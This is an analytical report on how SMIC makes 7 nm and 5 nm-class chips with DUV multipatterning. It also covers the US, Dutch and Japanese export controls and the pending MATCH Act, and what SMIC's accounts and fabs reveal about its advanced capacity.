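# China's 7 nm and 5 nm chip production with imported tools, 2024–2026

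## How 7 nm and 5 nm chips are made without EUV

Shanghai-based Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that SMIC made and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without access to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which other leading chipmakers now use to print the finest parts of their processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. SMIC relies on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which also come mostly from ASML. Huawei, SMIC's main customer, uses the chips in smartphones and in the accelerators that train and run AI models. How many of these chips China can make, and how much they can improve, depends largely on what engineers can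 do with the older machines.

### Wafers, layers and node names

Chips are made on wafers, thin polished discs of nearly pure silicon that are usually 300 mm across. A wafer may hold thousands of small chips or only a few dozen large ones (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). Chip factories, called fabs, build the chips in dozens of layers. The transistors, the switches that do the computing, sit at the bottom, with layers of metal wiring above them. Small vertical plugs called vias connect one wiring layer to the next.

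Most layers go through much the same cycle. A deposition machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine, or scanner, then projects ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at several times its final size. Light makes the usual kind of resist soluble, so a developing bath washes away the exposed parts and leaves a stencil. An etching machine uses a reactive gas, often chlorine or bromine, to cut into the film where the stencil is open. The fab then strips off the remaining resist. In a wiring layer, it also fills the new trenches with a metal such as copper or tungsten, as Hacker describes in *How ASML took over the world*. The cycle then starts again, and each new pattern has to line up with the one beneath it. The accuracy of this alignment, measured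 in nanometres, is called overlay. A 7 nm chip needs more than 1,000 processing steps, according to MKS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, and the whole sequence takes months.

"7 nm" is a trade name for a manufacturing generation, or node, and no part of the chip has to measure 7 nm. The pitch, which is the distance from one edge of a wire to the same edge of the next, is a better guide to feature size. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives the tightest metal pitch for three nodes from Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry: 64 nm at the 16 nm node, 40 nm at the 7 nm node and 28 nm at the 5 nm node. Pitch can vary across the industry even for the same node name. An article on patterning research, SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density*, assumed metal pitches of 24 to 32 nm for the 7 nm and 5 nm generations together,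 well below the 40 nm of TSMC's 7 nm node.

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class process N+2 and uses N+3 for the successor that press reports often call 5 nm. A 2026 teardown by SemiAnalysis found that N+3 packs logic about as densely as TSMC's N6, a refinement of TSMC's 7 nm generation. Density or pitch is therefore a better basis than the node name for comparing "Chinese 5 nm" with "Taiwanese 5 nm".

### What a single exposure can print

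How fine a pattern a scanner can print follows from one formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes with CD, the critical dimension, on the left. For a dense set of equal lines and gaps, CD is half the pitch:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process, including the resist, the shape of the illumination and the corrections built into the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but its physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

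An immersion scanner uses 193 nm light and has a film of water between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML, a numerical aperture (NA) above 1 was impossible without the water, and the company's best DUV optics now reach 1.35. Dividing 193 nm by 1.35 and multiplying by 0.25, the minimum k1, gives a half-pitch of just under 36 nm. The models that China has bought in the largest numbers, usually grouped together as the NXT:1980i, have a resolution of 38 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. That corresponds to a pitch of 76 nm and a k1 of about 0.27, which is almost at the minimum.

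The standard EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and has an NA of 0.33. Its mirrors collect less light than DUV lenses do, but the wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which matters far more. Dividing the wavelength by the NA gives 41 nm, which puts the theoretical minimum half-pitch at about 10 nm. Production needs some margin above that minimum. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) targets wiring at pitches of 28 to 36 nm in a single exposure on such a machine. The tightest pitch, 28 nm, has a half-pitch of 14 nm and needs a k1 of 0.34.

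The wires of a TSMC 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of 20 nm. To print them in a single exposure, an immersion scanner would need a k1 of 0.14, which is impossible. The scanner can still make them if the fab patterns the layer in more than one step.

### Splitting a layer between exposures

The techniques for doing this are called multipatterning. The most direct is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. If a layer needs wires every 40 nm, the fab puts every other wire on one mask, where they sit 80 nm apart and the scanner can resolve them. It prints that half of the pattern and etches it into a hard film on the wafer. Then it coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the remaining wires from a second mask, and etches them into the gaps. Triple and quadruple versions work the same way with more masks.

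To decide which feature goes on which mask, *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) treats each feature as a point in a network and links any two that are too close to print together. Linked points must go on different masks, so assigning the masks is equivalent to colouring a map so that no neighbours share a colour, with one colour per mask.

The weakness of LELE is aligning the second mask with the first. EEJournal reported in 2013 that this worry was pushing engineers toward other methods. Tom's Hardware gives the NXT:1980i an overlay of 2.5 nm between layers printed on different machines of that model. If the second set of wires lands 2.5 nm too far to the left, the 20 nm gap on one side shrinks to 17.5 nm and the gap on the other side grows to 22.5 nm. The narrower gap can short-circuit or leak.

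With three masks, the errors add up. If the scanner aligns the second and third patterns separately to the first, each may be off by 2.5 nm in a different direction, so they can miss each other by 5 nm at worst. Independent errors usually combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a more typical figure of 3.5 nm. The vias in the next layer then have to land on wires that each mask has shifted by its own amount. Newer scanners align more accurately. The NXT:2100i has an overlay of 1.3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

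### Printing once and multiplying the lines

Self-aligned patterning avoids much of this problem because the scanner prints the dense lines only once, and deposition and etching then multiply them. In self-aligned double patterning (SADP), the fab prints coarse ridges called mandrels and coats them evenly with a thin film. It then etches straight down, removing the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them but leaving it on the side walls. Next it dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain where each ridge stood, giving twice as many lines at half the pitch. The spacers' positions depend on the width of the ridge and the thickness of the film, not on a second exposure.

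Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) does this twice. The SPIE article walks through a recipe for fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the body of a modern transistor:

1. An immersion scanner prints lines at a pitch of 90 nm, and an etch transfers them into the mandrel material.
2. Atomic layer deposition, which grows a film about one layer of atoms at a time, coats the mandrels with silicon dioxide, and a fluorine plasma etches this back to the side walls.
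3. An oxygen plasma removes the mandrels, and dilute acid cleans the wafer.
4. The walls that are left serve as the stencil for a second, finer set of mandrels in the material beneath. A second round of silicon dioxide coats these, another fluorine etch follows, and a chlorine plasma removes the second mandrels.
5. Further etching carries the pattern down into a layer of silicon nitride and then into the silicon.

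SAQP divides a 90 nm pitch by four, giving a final pitch of 22.5 nm from a single exposure. SemiAnalysis describes SAQP as four layers of lithography that have to line up, which better describes four rounds of litho-etch.

SAQP still requires precision, but relies more on other machines to provide it. If a film is slightly too thick or a mandrel slightly too wide, the gaps between the finished lines alternate between wide and narrow, a fault known as pitch walk. The SPIE recipe kept the average pitch walk to 0.5 nm and the variation in fin width to 0.6 nm. Roughness was harder to control. The lines kept a fairly constant width, but they wandered from side to side by more than the specification allowed. The SPIE paper also describes measurement as one of the most important factors in getting SAQP to work. Electron microscopes checked line widths, and readings of scattered light were used to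 correct later steps. These were preliminary results from research wafers, and a production line has to achieve this precision on every wafer.

Spacers also form only parallel lines, joined into loops at the ends of each mandrel. A circuit needs lines that start and stop in particular places, so the fab has to cut them, which takes more masks. Neighbouring lines are so close together that a cut meant for one can easily damage the next. One remedy, described by SemiWiki, is to make alternate lines from different materials and use etches that remove only one of them. This tolerates more misalignment but takes three masks, one to define the two sets of lines and one to cut each set. Circuit designers also have to draw the layer as straight parallel tracks. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) lists this restricted layout as the main drawback of SADP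 and SAQP, and overlay error and expense as the drawbacks of repeated litho-etch.

A fab can also combine the methods. Chen, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, analyses a SMIC patent application that uses both and concludes that the company wanted looser pitches and more freedom for designers, and accepted some loss of density. A patent application does not prove that a method is in production, but it does show what a company's engineers are working on.

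### The price in tools, time and yield

The SPIE recipe has one exposure, two spacer depositions, a wet clean and at least six plasma steps. A single EUV exposure followed by an etch would replace most of these steps. A fab without EUV therefore needs more deposition and etch machines for the same number of wafers, along with more instruments to check the intermediate results. Export controls on these tools affect the 7 nm route almost as directly as controls on scanners do. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* notes that deposition and etch steps increased significantly as the industry came to rely less on lithography alone.

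Scanner time also goes up because of the LELE layers and the cuts. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip, about a dozen of them on critical layers that a DUV scanner has to expose two to four times. They estimate that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines. That estimate assumes repeated exposure for every critical layer. SAQP takes less scanner time and more etching, so the true ratio depends on SMIC's mix of methods, which it does not publish.

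Fabs state capacity as the number of 300 mm wafers a line can start each month. (A 200 mm wafer has less than half the area, so figures for the two sizes are not directly comparable.) Multipatterning lowers capacity because each wafer needs more passes through the scanner. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical ceiling of an NXT:1980-class scanner at 2.4 million wafer passes a year, or 200,000 a month. Tom's Hardware reports up to 34 patterning steps for a 7 nm chip made with DUV alone. If each step were one pass, a scanner running at the theoretical ceiling could process fewer than 6,000 wafers a month. Actual output would be lower because scanners have downtime and the wafers also need exposures for their coarser layers, although older machines can handle many of those.

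Two fabs with the same capacity in wafers per month can ship very different numbers of working chips, because their yields can differ. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it falls as flaws become more frequent and as chips get larger. Each additional manufacturing step can also ruin some chips. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.95 percent of the chips intact, about 61 percent would survive, and another 200 such steps would reduce that to 55 percent. Real steps vary enormously in risk, so these figures only illustrate how small losses compound.

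The method's cost is not prohibitive, at least for a company with state support. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling the lithography cost of a 14 nm-class process would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 19 percent, because lithography is one expense among many. That figure excludes the cost of chips lost to lower yield. SemiAnalysis also described SAQP as the furthest a DUV generation can be stretched economically.

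### The precedent at 7 nm and the harder step to 5 nm

Other chipmakers had already shown how to reach 7 nm without EUV. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, and its original process, N7, used only DUV light, as Shilov (2019) reported in *TSMC: N7+ EUV Process Technology in High Volume*. The following year TSMC introduced a variant called N7+, which used EUV on up to four layers and raised density by 15 to 20 percent. N7 already supplied 22 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2019, and the company claimed that defects had fallen faster than in any of its earlier processes. Intel also made 7 nm-class products without EUV, according to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. TechInsights expects the method to lengthen production times and probably lower yields. TSMC could buy the best tools of every kind while it perfected N7, but SMIC cannot.

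Making 5 nm chips without EUV has no such precedent. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV on up to 14 layers and is about 1.8 times as dense as N7, according to AnandTech's *TSMC: First 7nm EUV Chips Taped Out*. The table uses TSMC's pitches in the resolution formula to give the k1 that each method would need. A k1 below 0.25 is impossible.

| TSMC node | Tightest metal pitch | One immersion exposure | Immersion, pitch halved | Immersion, pitch quartered | One EUV exposure |
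|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 64 nm | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 7 nm | 40 nm | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 5 nm | 28 nm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

At 7 nm, halving the pitch is just enough for the finest wires, although fins may already need quadrupling. At 5 nm, the wires need quadrupling too. SemiAnalysis calculated the same k1 factor of 0.39 and concluded that an immersion scanner could make the 28 nm pitch without EUV, at a higher cost, but one that a state like China could afford. The arithmetic supports the conclusion that the lines themselves can be made this way.

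The cuts and vias are harder to pattern. An immersion scanner cannot place two features closer than about 76 nm apart in one exposure. Vias on neighbouring wires may sit only 40 nm apart on a 7 nm chip, so they need at least two masks. On a 5 nm chip, where the spacing may be only 28 nm, they need at least three, and more where vias crowd together in both directions. Designers can forbid the tightest arrangements, but that lowers density, and higher density was the reason for moving to 5 nm. Alignment must also be more precise, since an overlay error of 2.5 nm is an eighth of the gap between wires at 7 nm and more than a sixth at 5 nm. Hacker estimates that one EUV exposure can replace three or four patterning cycles on a 7 nm chip, and that a 5 nm chip without EUV might take as many as a hundred steps.

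Analysts disagree about how much the lack of EUV limits China. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* argues that China cannot "effectively" pursue nodes below 7 nm without it. TechInsights expects multipatterning to take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially to 3 nm, at lower yield and higher cost, which a government set on self-sufficiency might accept. They differ mostly over what counts as effective, and SMIC has already moved some way past its first 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and described it as a scaled version of the 7 nm-class process, made without EUV and still short of a true 5 nm equivalent. SemiAnalysis adds that N+3 needs far more aggressive multipatterning than TSMC's N6 to reach a similar density, and that it trails N6 in maturity and cost.

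## What the export controls forbid and what they allow

The governments of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan decide which foreign machines Chinese chipmakers may buy. Few of their rules ban a sale outright. Most require the seller to apply for a licence and set the standard officials use to judge the application. Under a "case by case" policy the seller has a real chance of approval, while under a "presumption of denial" officials refuse unless the seller persuades them otherwise.

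### How the controls built up

The ban on EUV machines began with a Chinese customer's order for one ASML machine. The machine had too little American content to fall under US law, so US officials lobbied the Dutch government. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the licence lapsed, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a December 2026 opinion piece by amuse on X. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the Dutch decision to July 2019 and identifies the buyer as SMIC.

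Around the same time, the US Commerce Department began adding China's main chip companies to its Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. Huawei was added in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. SMIC's entry targeted equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, as quoted by CSIS. An EUV machine fits that description, but an etching machine that can cut 7 nm patterns can usually cut 28 nm patterns too, so it is hard to call it uniquely required for either.

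The Entity List alone covers American goods and foreign goods with enough American content. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to other goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The first Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei in 2020.

In October 2022 the Biden administration extended export controls beyond listed companies. It required licences to export some equipment to anywhere in China, restricted other items if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips, and limited the help that American people and companies could give. For logic chips, the US regulations count the 16/14 nm node and anything below it as advanced. Before October 2022, CSIS found, toolmakers could legally help plan an advanced Chinese fab, install and repair its machines and,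 in some cases, do contract research on its manufacturing process.

American rules would have achieved little if Chinese fabs could still order from ASML, or from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington in January 2023 and reportedly reached an informal agreement, but Fedasiuk and Torres note that its precise details have never become public. In July 2023, Japan's trade ministry began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment, covering cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch government began requiring them in September for ASML's NXT:2000i and more capable immersion scanners, which effectively ended shipments of those models to China, according to Tom's Hardware.

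Controls on the less capable NXT:1980i came later. A US rule of October 2023 covered it and the older NXT:1970i, but only for certain advanced fabs. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to both models, and ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would issue the licences from then on. Chinese buyers had stockpiled machines in the meantime. Dutch officials still approve individual exports of the NXT:1980i, so the trade continues.

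The last big American revision came in December 2024, when the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. It also restricted software that could adapt DUV scanners for multipatterning. Fedasiuk and Torres call that restriction a meaningful speed bump but not enough to slow Huawei's ambitions.

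ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published in June 2026, found no substantive update to the US rules on chipmaking tools after December 2024. A later Commerce rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns AI chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In 2025 Trump loosened the controls by suspending for one year a new rule that extended them to the affiliates of listed companies.

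In 2026 China responded by adopting decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A toolmaker that obeys US export controls could therefore break Chinese law.

### The tool, the buyer and the use

Officials can block a sale because of the machine, the buyer or what the buyer will make with it. They could therefore treat two Chinese orders for the same ASML NXT:1980i differently if one came from a fab on the Entity List that makes 7 nm processors and the other from an unlisted company that makes 28 nm chips for cars.

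Both orders pass the test on the machine itself, because a Chinese buyer can get the Dutch licence that an NXT:1980i needs. Neither fab could buy an EUV machine or an NXT:2000i, because the controls on those machines apply to the whole country. The 7 nm fab's order fails the other two tests, since the fab is on the list and the chips it makes count as advanced. The 28 nm fab's order passes both, so ASML can ship the scanner once the Dutch government approves.

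The controls are harder to enforce when only the buyer or only the intended use is restricted. If an unlisted company secretly plans a 7 nm line, only the end-use rule bars the sale, and officials have to find out about the plan. Fedasiuk and Torres object that current controls rely heavily on the production node or end use that the buyer declares. A listed company may also want a scanner for a line that really will make 28 nm chips. SMIC runs both older and advanced lines, and the wording of its Entity List entry did not make clear what it could buy for the older ones.

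The Dutch government has not explained publicly which Chinese fabs may receive an NXT:1980i, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, which summarises a September 2026 study by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. Trade data show that it approves many applications, but outsiders cannot tell on what grounds.

Controls on specific buyers can cover only companies that officials know about. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) notes that most Chinese companies can still buy the less advanced immersion scanners because the bans on these models apply only to specific entities. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) describes substitute companies that could still receive American tools after Washington had restricted other Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department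 may not have restricted these substitutes until December 2024. Officials also have to assess each subsidiary or affiliate of a listed company separately, so operating under a new name can delay restrictions.

Another gap depends on where the seller is based. Ball (2025), a former White House adviser, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that US rules largely forbid American companies to sell Chinese firms etching, deposition and inspection tools, while Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell tools that do the same job. Ball considered this the worst outcome for the United States, because it loses the revenue without stopping China from getting the technology.

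### How a lawful scanner can end up making 7 nm chips

Fabs can use the same scanner for different process nodes. A 28 nm fab can print its critical layers more or less directly with an NXT:1980i, and a 7 nm fab can use the same machine with multipatterning. The two fabs differ in their masks, process recipes and other machines, all of which a fab can change after the scanner arrives.

The CTS study describes several ways to do this. The owner can upgrade the original line to a finer node, or move the scanner or its key parts to a restricted fab. It can also leave the scanner in place and ship half-finished wafers between sites, so that the unrestricted fab does the critical exposures and the restricted one does the rest. The last method would be particularly hard to detect, because an inspector would find the scanner at its licensed site.

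How often this happens is much less certain than whether it is possible. Ball told Congress that Chinese companies either stockpile the NXT:1980i or divert it to advanced lines, but did not name a fab. Reassigning a tool also has drawbacks, as Tom's Hardware notes, though a chipmaker with no better option will accept them. A restricted company can also keep using scanners it bought before the controls began, since a sales ban does not cover machines already in the country.

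### Repairs, parts and software

That makes servicing important. ASML's scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to an expert cited by CNAS. CNAS argues that withdrawing this maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners within a year. With regular care, they might last up to 30 years.

US law bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing tools in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, ChinaTalk reports. As of November 2024, they could still support older production lines, according to CSIS. The Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs even when they would now block the sale of the same model. ASML can therefore repair a scanner in a known 7 nm fab, although it could not sell that fab a new one.

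Some lawyers and analysts think Washington needs no new law to stop allied firms from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. General Prohibition 10 of the US regulations forbids anyone to service an item subject to US rules if they know that it was involved in a violation. CNAS argues that these fabs have probably obtained equipment in breach of the controls, which would give officials a legal basis to stop the servicing. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) also argues that existing rules offer a response to continued servicing. But applying the prohibition requires knowing which machine was involved in which violation.

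The controls on components depend on who buys them and for what. CSIS concluded that, after the rules of 2022 and 2023, Chinese toolmakers could no longer legally obtain American subcomponents or technical expertise. Ball testified a year later that many specialised components remained uncontrolled, and that US and allied firms could still sell China some parts used in EUV machines. The two accounts may describe different parts, but Chinese companies evidently kept some access.

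### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would replace much of this patchwork with countrywide controls. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate in April 2026. The main texts are the version that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the Senate bill, U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

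Both would first send US officials to negotiate with allied countries that make critical equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. Those countries would have a fixed period to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. If they did not, Commerce would have to impose US controls on their companies' exports. Arguing against the bill, amuse on X points out that existing law asks the president to seek allied cooperation only "to the extent possible".

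In the example of the two orders, the 28 nm fab's order would now fail as well. Exports of immersion scanners to anywhere in China would be refused or face a presumption of refusal, except to plants that foreign companies already own and operate there, such as TSMC's fab in Nanjing.

The bill would also apply the strictest controls to every facility of a listed company, including SMIC plants that make only older chips. Supporters say this would stop SMIC and others from buying tools for older plants and redeploying them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Chinese toolmakers would face the same restrictions as advanced fabs, which could cut off foreign parts for Chinese-made scanners.

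| | House committee text | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| New immersion scanners for Chinese-owned fabs | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing at the targeted fabs | Licence needed | Licence needed, with a policy of denial |
| Companies covered by name or by reference to earlier law | SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC | The same, plus Huawei and Hua Hong |
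| Expiry | After five years | None |

The Senate bill allows at most 240 days, which is the basic period in the House text. To grant extra time under either version, officials would have to certify that the ally was taking concrete steps and report on what they were doing to prevent stockpiling. The Senate bill also requires officials to certify, before imposing controls on an ally, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security. In the House text, the controls follow unless officials certify that every ally has complied. The Senate condition could matter as much as the deadline, because it would probably give a reluctant administration more room for delay.

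Both texts cover foreign companies' products that have any controlled American content or contain a chip presumably designed or made with US technology. American tools and software are so common in the chip industry that hardly any modern machine would fall outside that definition.

The House committee changed the bill's servicing provisions the most. The original House bill called for a policy of denying licences for servicing. The committee text only requires a licence, but officials would have to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, which face a presumption of denial. The bill defines servicing as work such as repair, calibration, training and software updates, whether in person or remote. A replacement part shipped from the Netherlands would instead be an export, and the House text prohibits such exports to the targeted fabs if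 the Dutch government does not align its controls with US ones. ASML might then get permission to send an engineer but not the part.

### The bill in December 2026

The House committee approved its amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Supporters then tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Senators proposed a version with the 150-day deadline as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, and on 12 November three House committee chairmen called for the act to be included in the final package, according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

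Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the bill, which removed the last obstacle among the congressional negotiators. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the bill changed little, but that one change softened the servicing provisions. Toolmakers would need US permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban, which is close to the House text. The negotiators had not yet released the final wording, and press reports disagree about the deadline for allies. The Hindustan Times gives eight months, as in the House version, while Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, gives 150 days.

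Allied governments were still trying to stop the bill. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the aim was to keep it from passing, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another. The White House gave European officials little help and told them that the bill was Congress's idea. Japanese companies left their own meetings more hopeful, and thought the sponsors might give way on some of the broader provisions.

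Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, and the final vote is due before the holiday recess, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Even if Trump signed the bill on 31 December, the Senate's 150-day period would run to the end of May 2027 and the House's 240-day period to late August, or late October with an extension. Until an ally changed its rules or Commerce stepped in, Chinese fabs could keep applying for the NXT:1980i under the existing Dutch system.

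## Which advanced fabs exist or are being built in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere

Neither SMIC nor the Hua Hong group, which includes China's second-largest foundry, publishes a list of the plants where it makes or plans to make 7 nm chips. Both have companies listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so they must disclose large investments, share issues and changes of ownership. These filings are reliable on investment and ownership but contain little about advanced nodes. Most press reports of where 7 nm lines are located rely on unnamed sources or analysts' models.

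Plants can also be at different stages. A finished building may stand without machines for months, and engineers then need more time to install and tune them before steady production begins. The table gives the furthest stage that the evidence supports at each site for chips of 7 nm or better.

| Site | Operator and owners | What it makes or plans | Furthest stage for 7 nm or better |
|---|---|---|---|
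| SMIC South (SMSC), Shanghai | SMIC holds 41.6 percent, mostly state-backed funds the rest | 14 nm and below | Production |
| Fab 6, Shanghai | Huali, part of the Hua Hong group | 28 nm and 22 nm, with 7 nm planned | Test production, according to unnamed sources |
| "8a", location unreported | Hua Hong group | Unknown | Construction, according to unnamed sources |
| SMIC's Beijing plants | SMIC, through several subsidiaries | Older nodes, reportedly also 14 nm and 7 nm | Production, according to unnamed sources |
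| SMIC's Shenzhen plants | SMIC | Not broken down by node | Advanced lines, according to one research firm |
| PengXinWei, southern China | Linked to Huawei | Chip development for Huawei | Pilot lines, according to unnamed sources |
| Dongguan Guangmao, southern China | Linked to Huawei | Chips more advanced than 10 nm | A target, according to unnamed sources |
| Three plants to serve Huawei | Unclear | AI chips | Plans, according to unnamed sources |

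### What SMIC's accounts reveal

SMIC's capital spending was $8.1 billion in 2025, up 10.5 percent from the year before, according to Pan and Kim (2026), in *SMIC reports 60.7% increase in fourth-quarter profit*. The cash flow statement in SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) lists slightly more, $8.4 billion, in payments for property, plant and equipment. The company expected to spend about the same in 2026. It spent $1.6 billion in the first quarter and $1.8 billion in the second, according to AnySilicon's *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion*. If it kept to that plan, it would spend about $4.7 billion in the second half.

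SMIC states its total capacity in "8-inch equivalents". A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch (200 mm) one, so SMIC multiplies its 12-inch capacity by 2.25 and adds its 8-inch capacity. The total passed 1 million equivalents a month in 2025 and reached 1.097 million in the second quarter of 2026. That equals the area of about 488,000 12-inch wafers, but SMIC could not make that many because part of the total comes from 8-inch lines. In the second quarter it added capacity for about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month, or 18,000 equivalents, which accounts for nearly all of that quarter's increase.

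SMIC used an average of 93.5 percent of its production capacity in 2025, eight percentage points more than in 2024. Utilisation was 93.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 93.7 percent in the second. The company aims for about 95 percent and keeps the rest for research and development, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), a news summary from a Taiwanese market research firm. These figures are averages across all of SMIC's lines, so a 7 nm line could be full or half empty without changing them much.

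None of these figures separates 7 nm from the rest. SMIC breaks down its revenue by region, wafer size and the product the chips go into, but not by node. Its annual report describes seven research projects, the most advanced at 28 nm, although TechInsights had already found an N+3 chip in a Huawei phone. SMIC also combines the accounts of its nine main subsidiaries into a single line and doesn't give revenue or assets for each.

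According to Nikkei's sources, China as a whole made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026, while SemiAnalysis modelled about 50,000 a month for SMIC alone in 2025. Those figures would be only 4 and 10 percent of SMIC's total capacity, so total capacity can't rule out either estimate.

SMIC's accounts contain a few indirect clues about its 7 nm sales. In 2025 it shipped 1.68 million more 8-inch-equivalent wafers than in 2024, and its wafer revenue rose by about $1.3 billion. That is roughly $780 for each extra wafer, compared with an average price of $933 in 2024. Unless SMIC cut its prices generally, most of the growth came from cheaper chips rather than 7 nm wafers, which are among the most expensive a foundry sells. SMIC's largest customer accounted for 8 percent of revenue, about $750 million. The company does not name its customers, but if Huawei bought everything through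 one account, it could have spent no more than that.

SMIC's revenue has since climbed quickly, reaching a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited AI-related demand, but the products he mentioned were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Data centres need many of these alongside their processors, and foundries usually make them on older nodes. The record revenue is therefore weak evidence that SMIC was making more 7 nm chips.

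### SMIC South in Shanghai

The clearest evidence of a 7 nm site concerns Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation (SMSC), which the press usually calls SMIC South. TrendForce describes it as the company that operates SMIC's processes at 14 nm and below, and Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) identifies it as the subsidiary that runs the 7 nm process.

On 29 December 2025 SMIC announced that it and other investors would put $7.778 billion into SMSC. Of this, $3.577 billion would be registered capital, which determines each owner's share, and $4.2 billion would go into reserves. The total is nearly what the whole SMIC group spent on plant and equipment in 2025.

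SMIC will own only 41.561 percent of SMSC after the increase, according to a notice summarised by Zhitong Finance (2025). The three phases of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a set of state funds known as the Big Fund, will hold 9.392, 14.885 and 8.361 percent respectively, almost a third of the company in total. The other owners include Shanghai investment funds. TrendForce also mentions six large state-owned banks among the new backers, but none of them appears in Zhitong Finance's list of shareholders, so their money probably comes through one of the funds.

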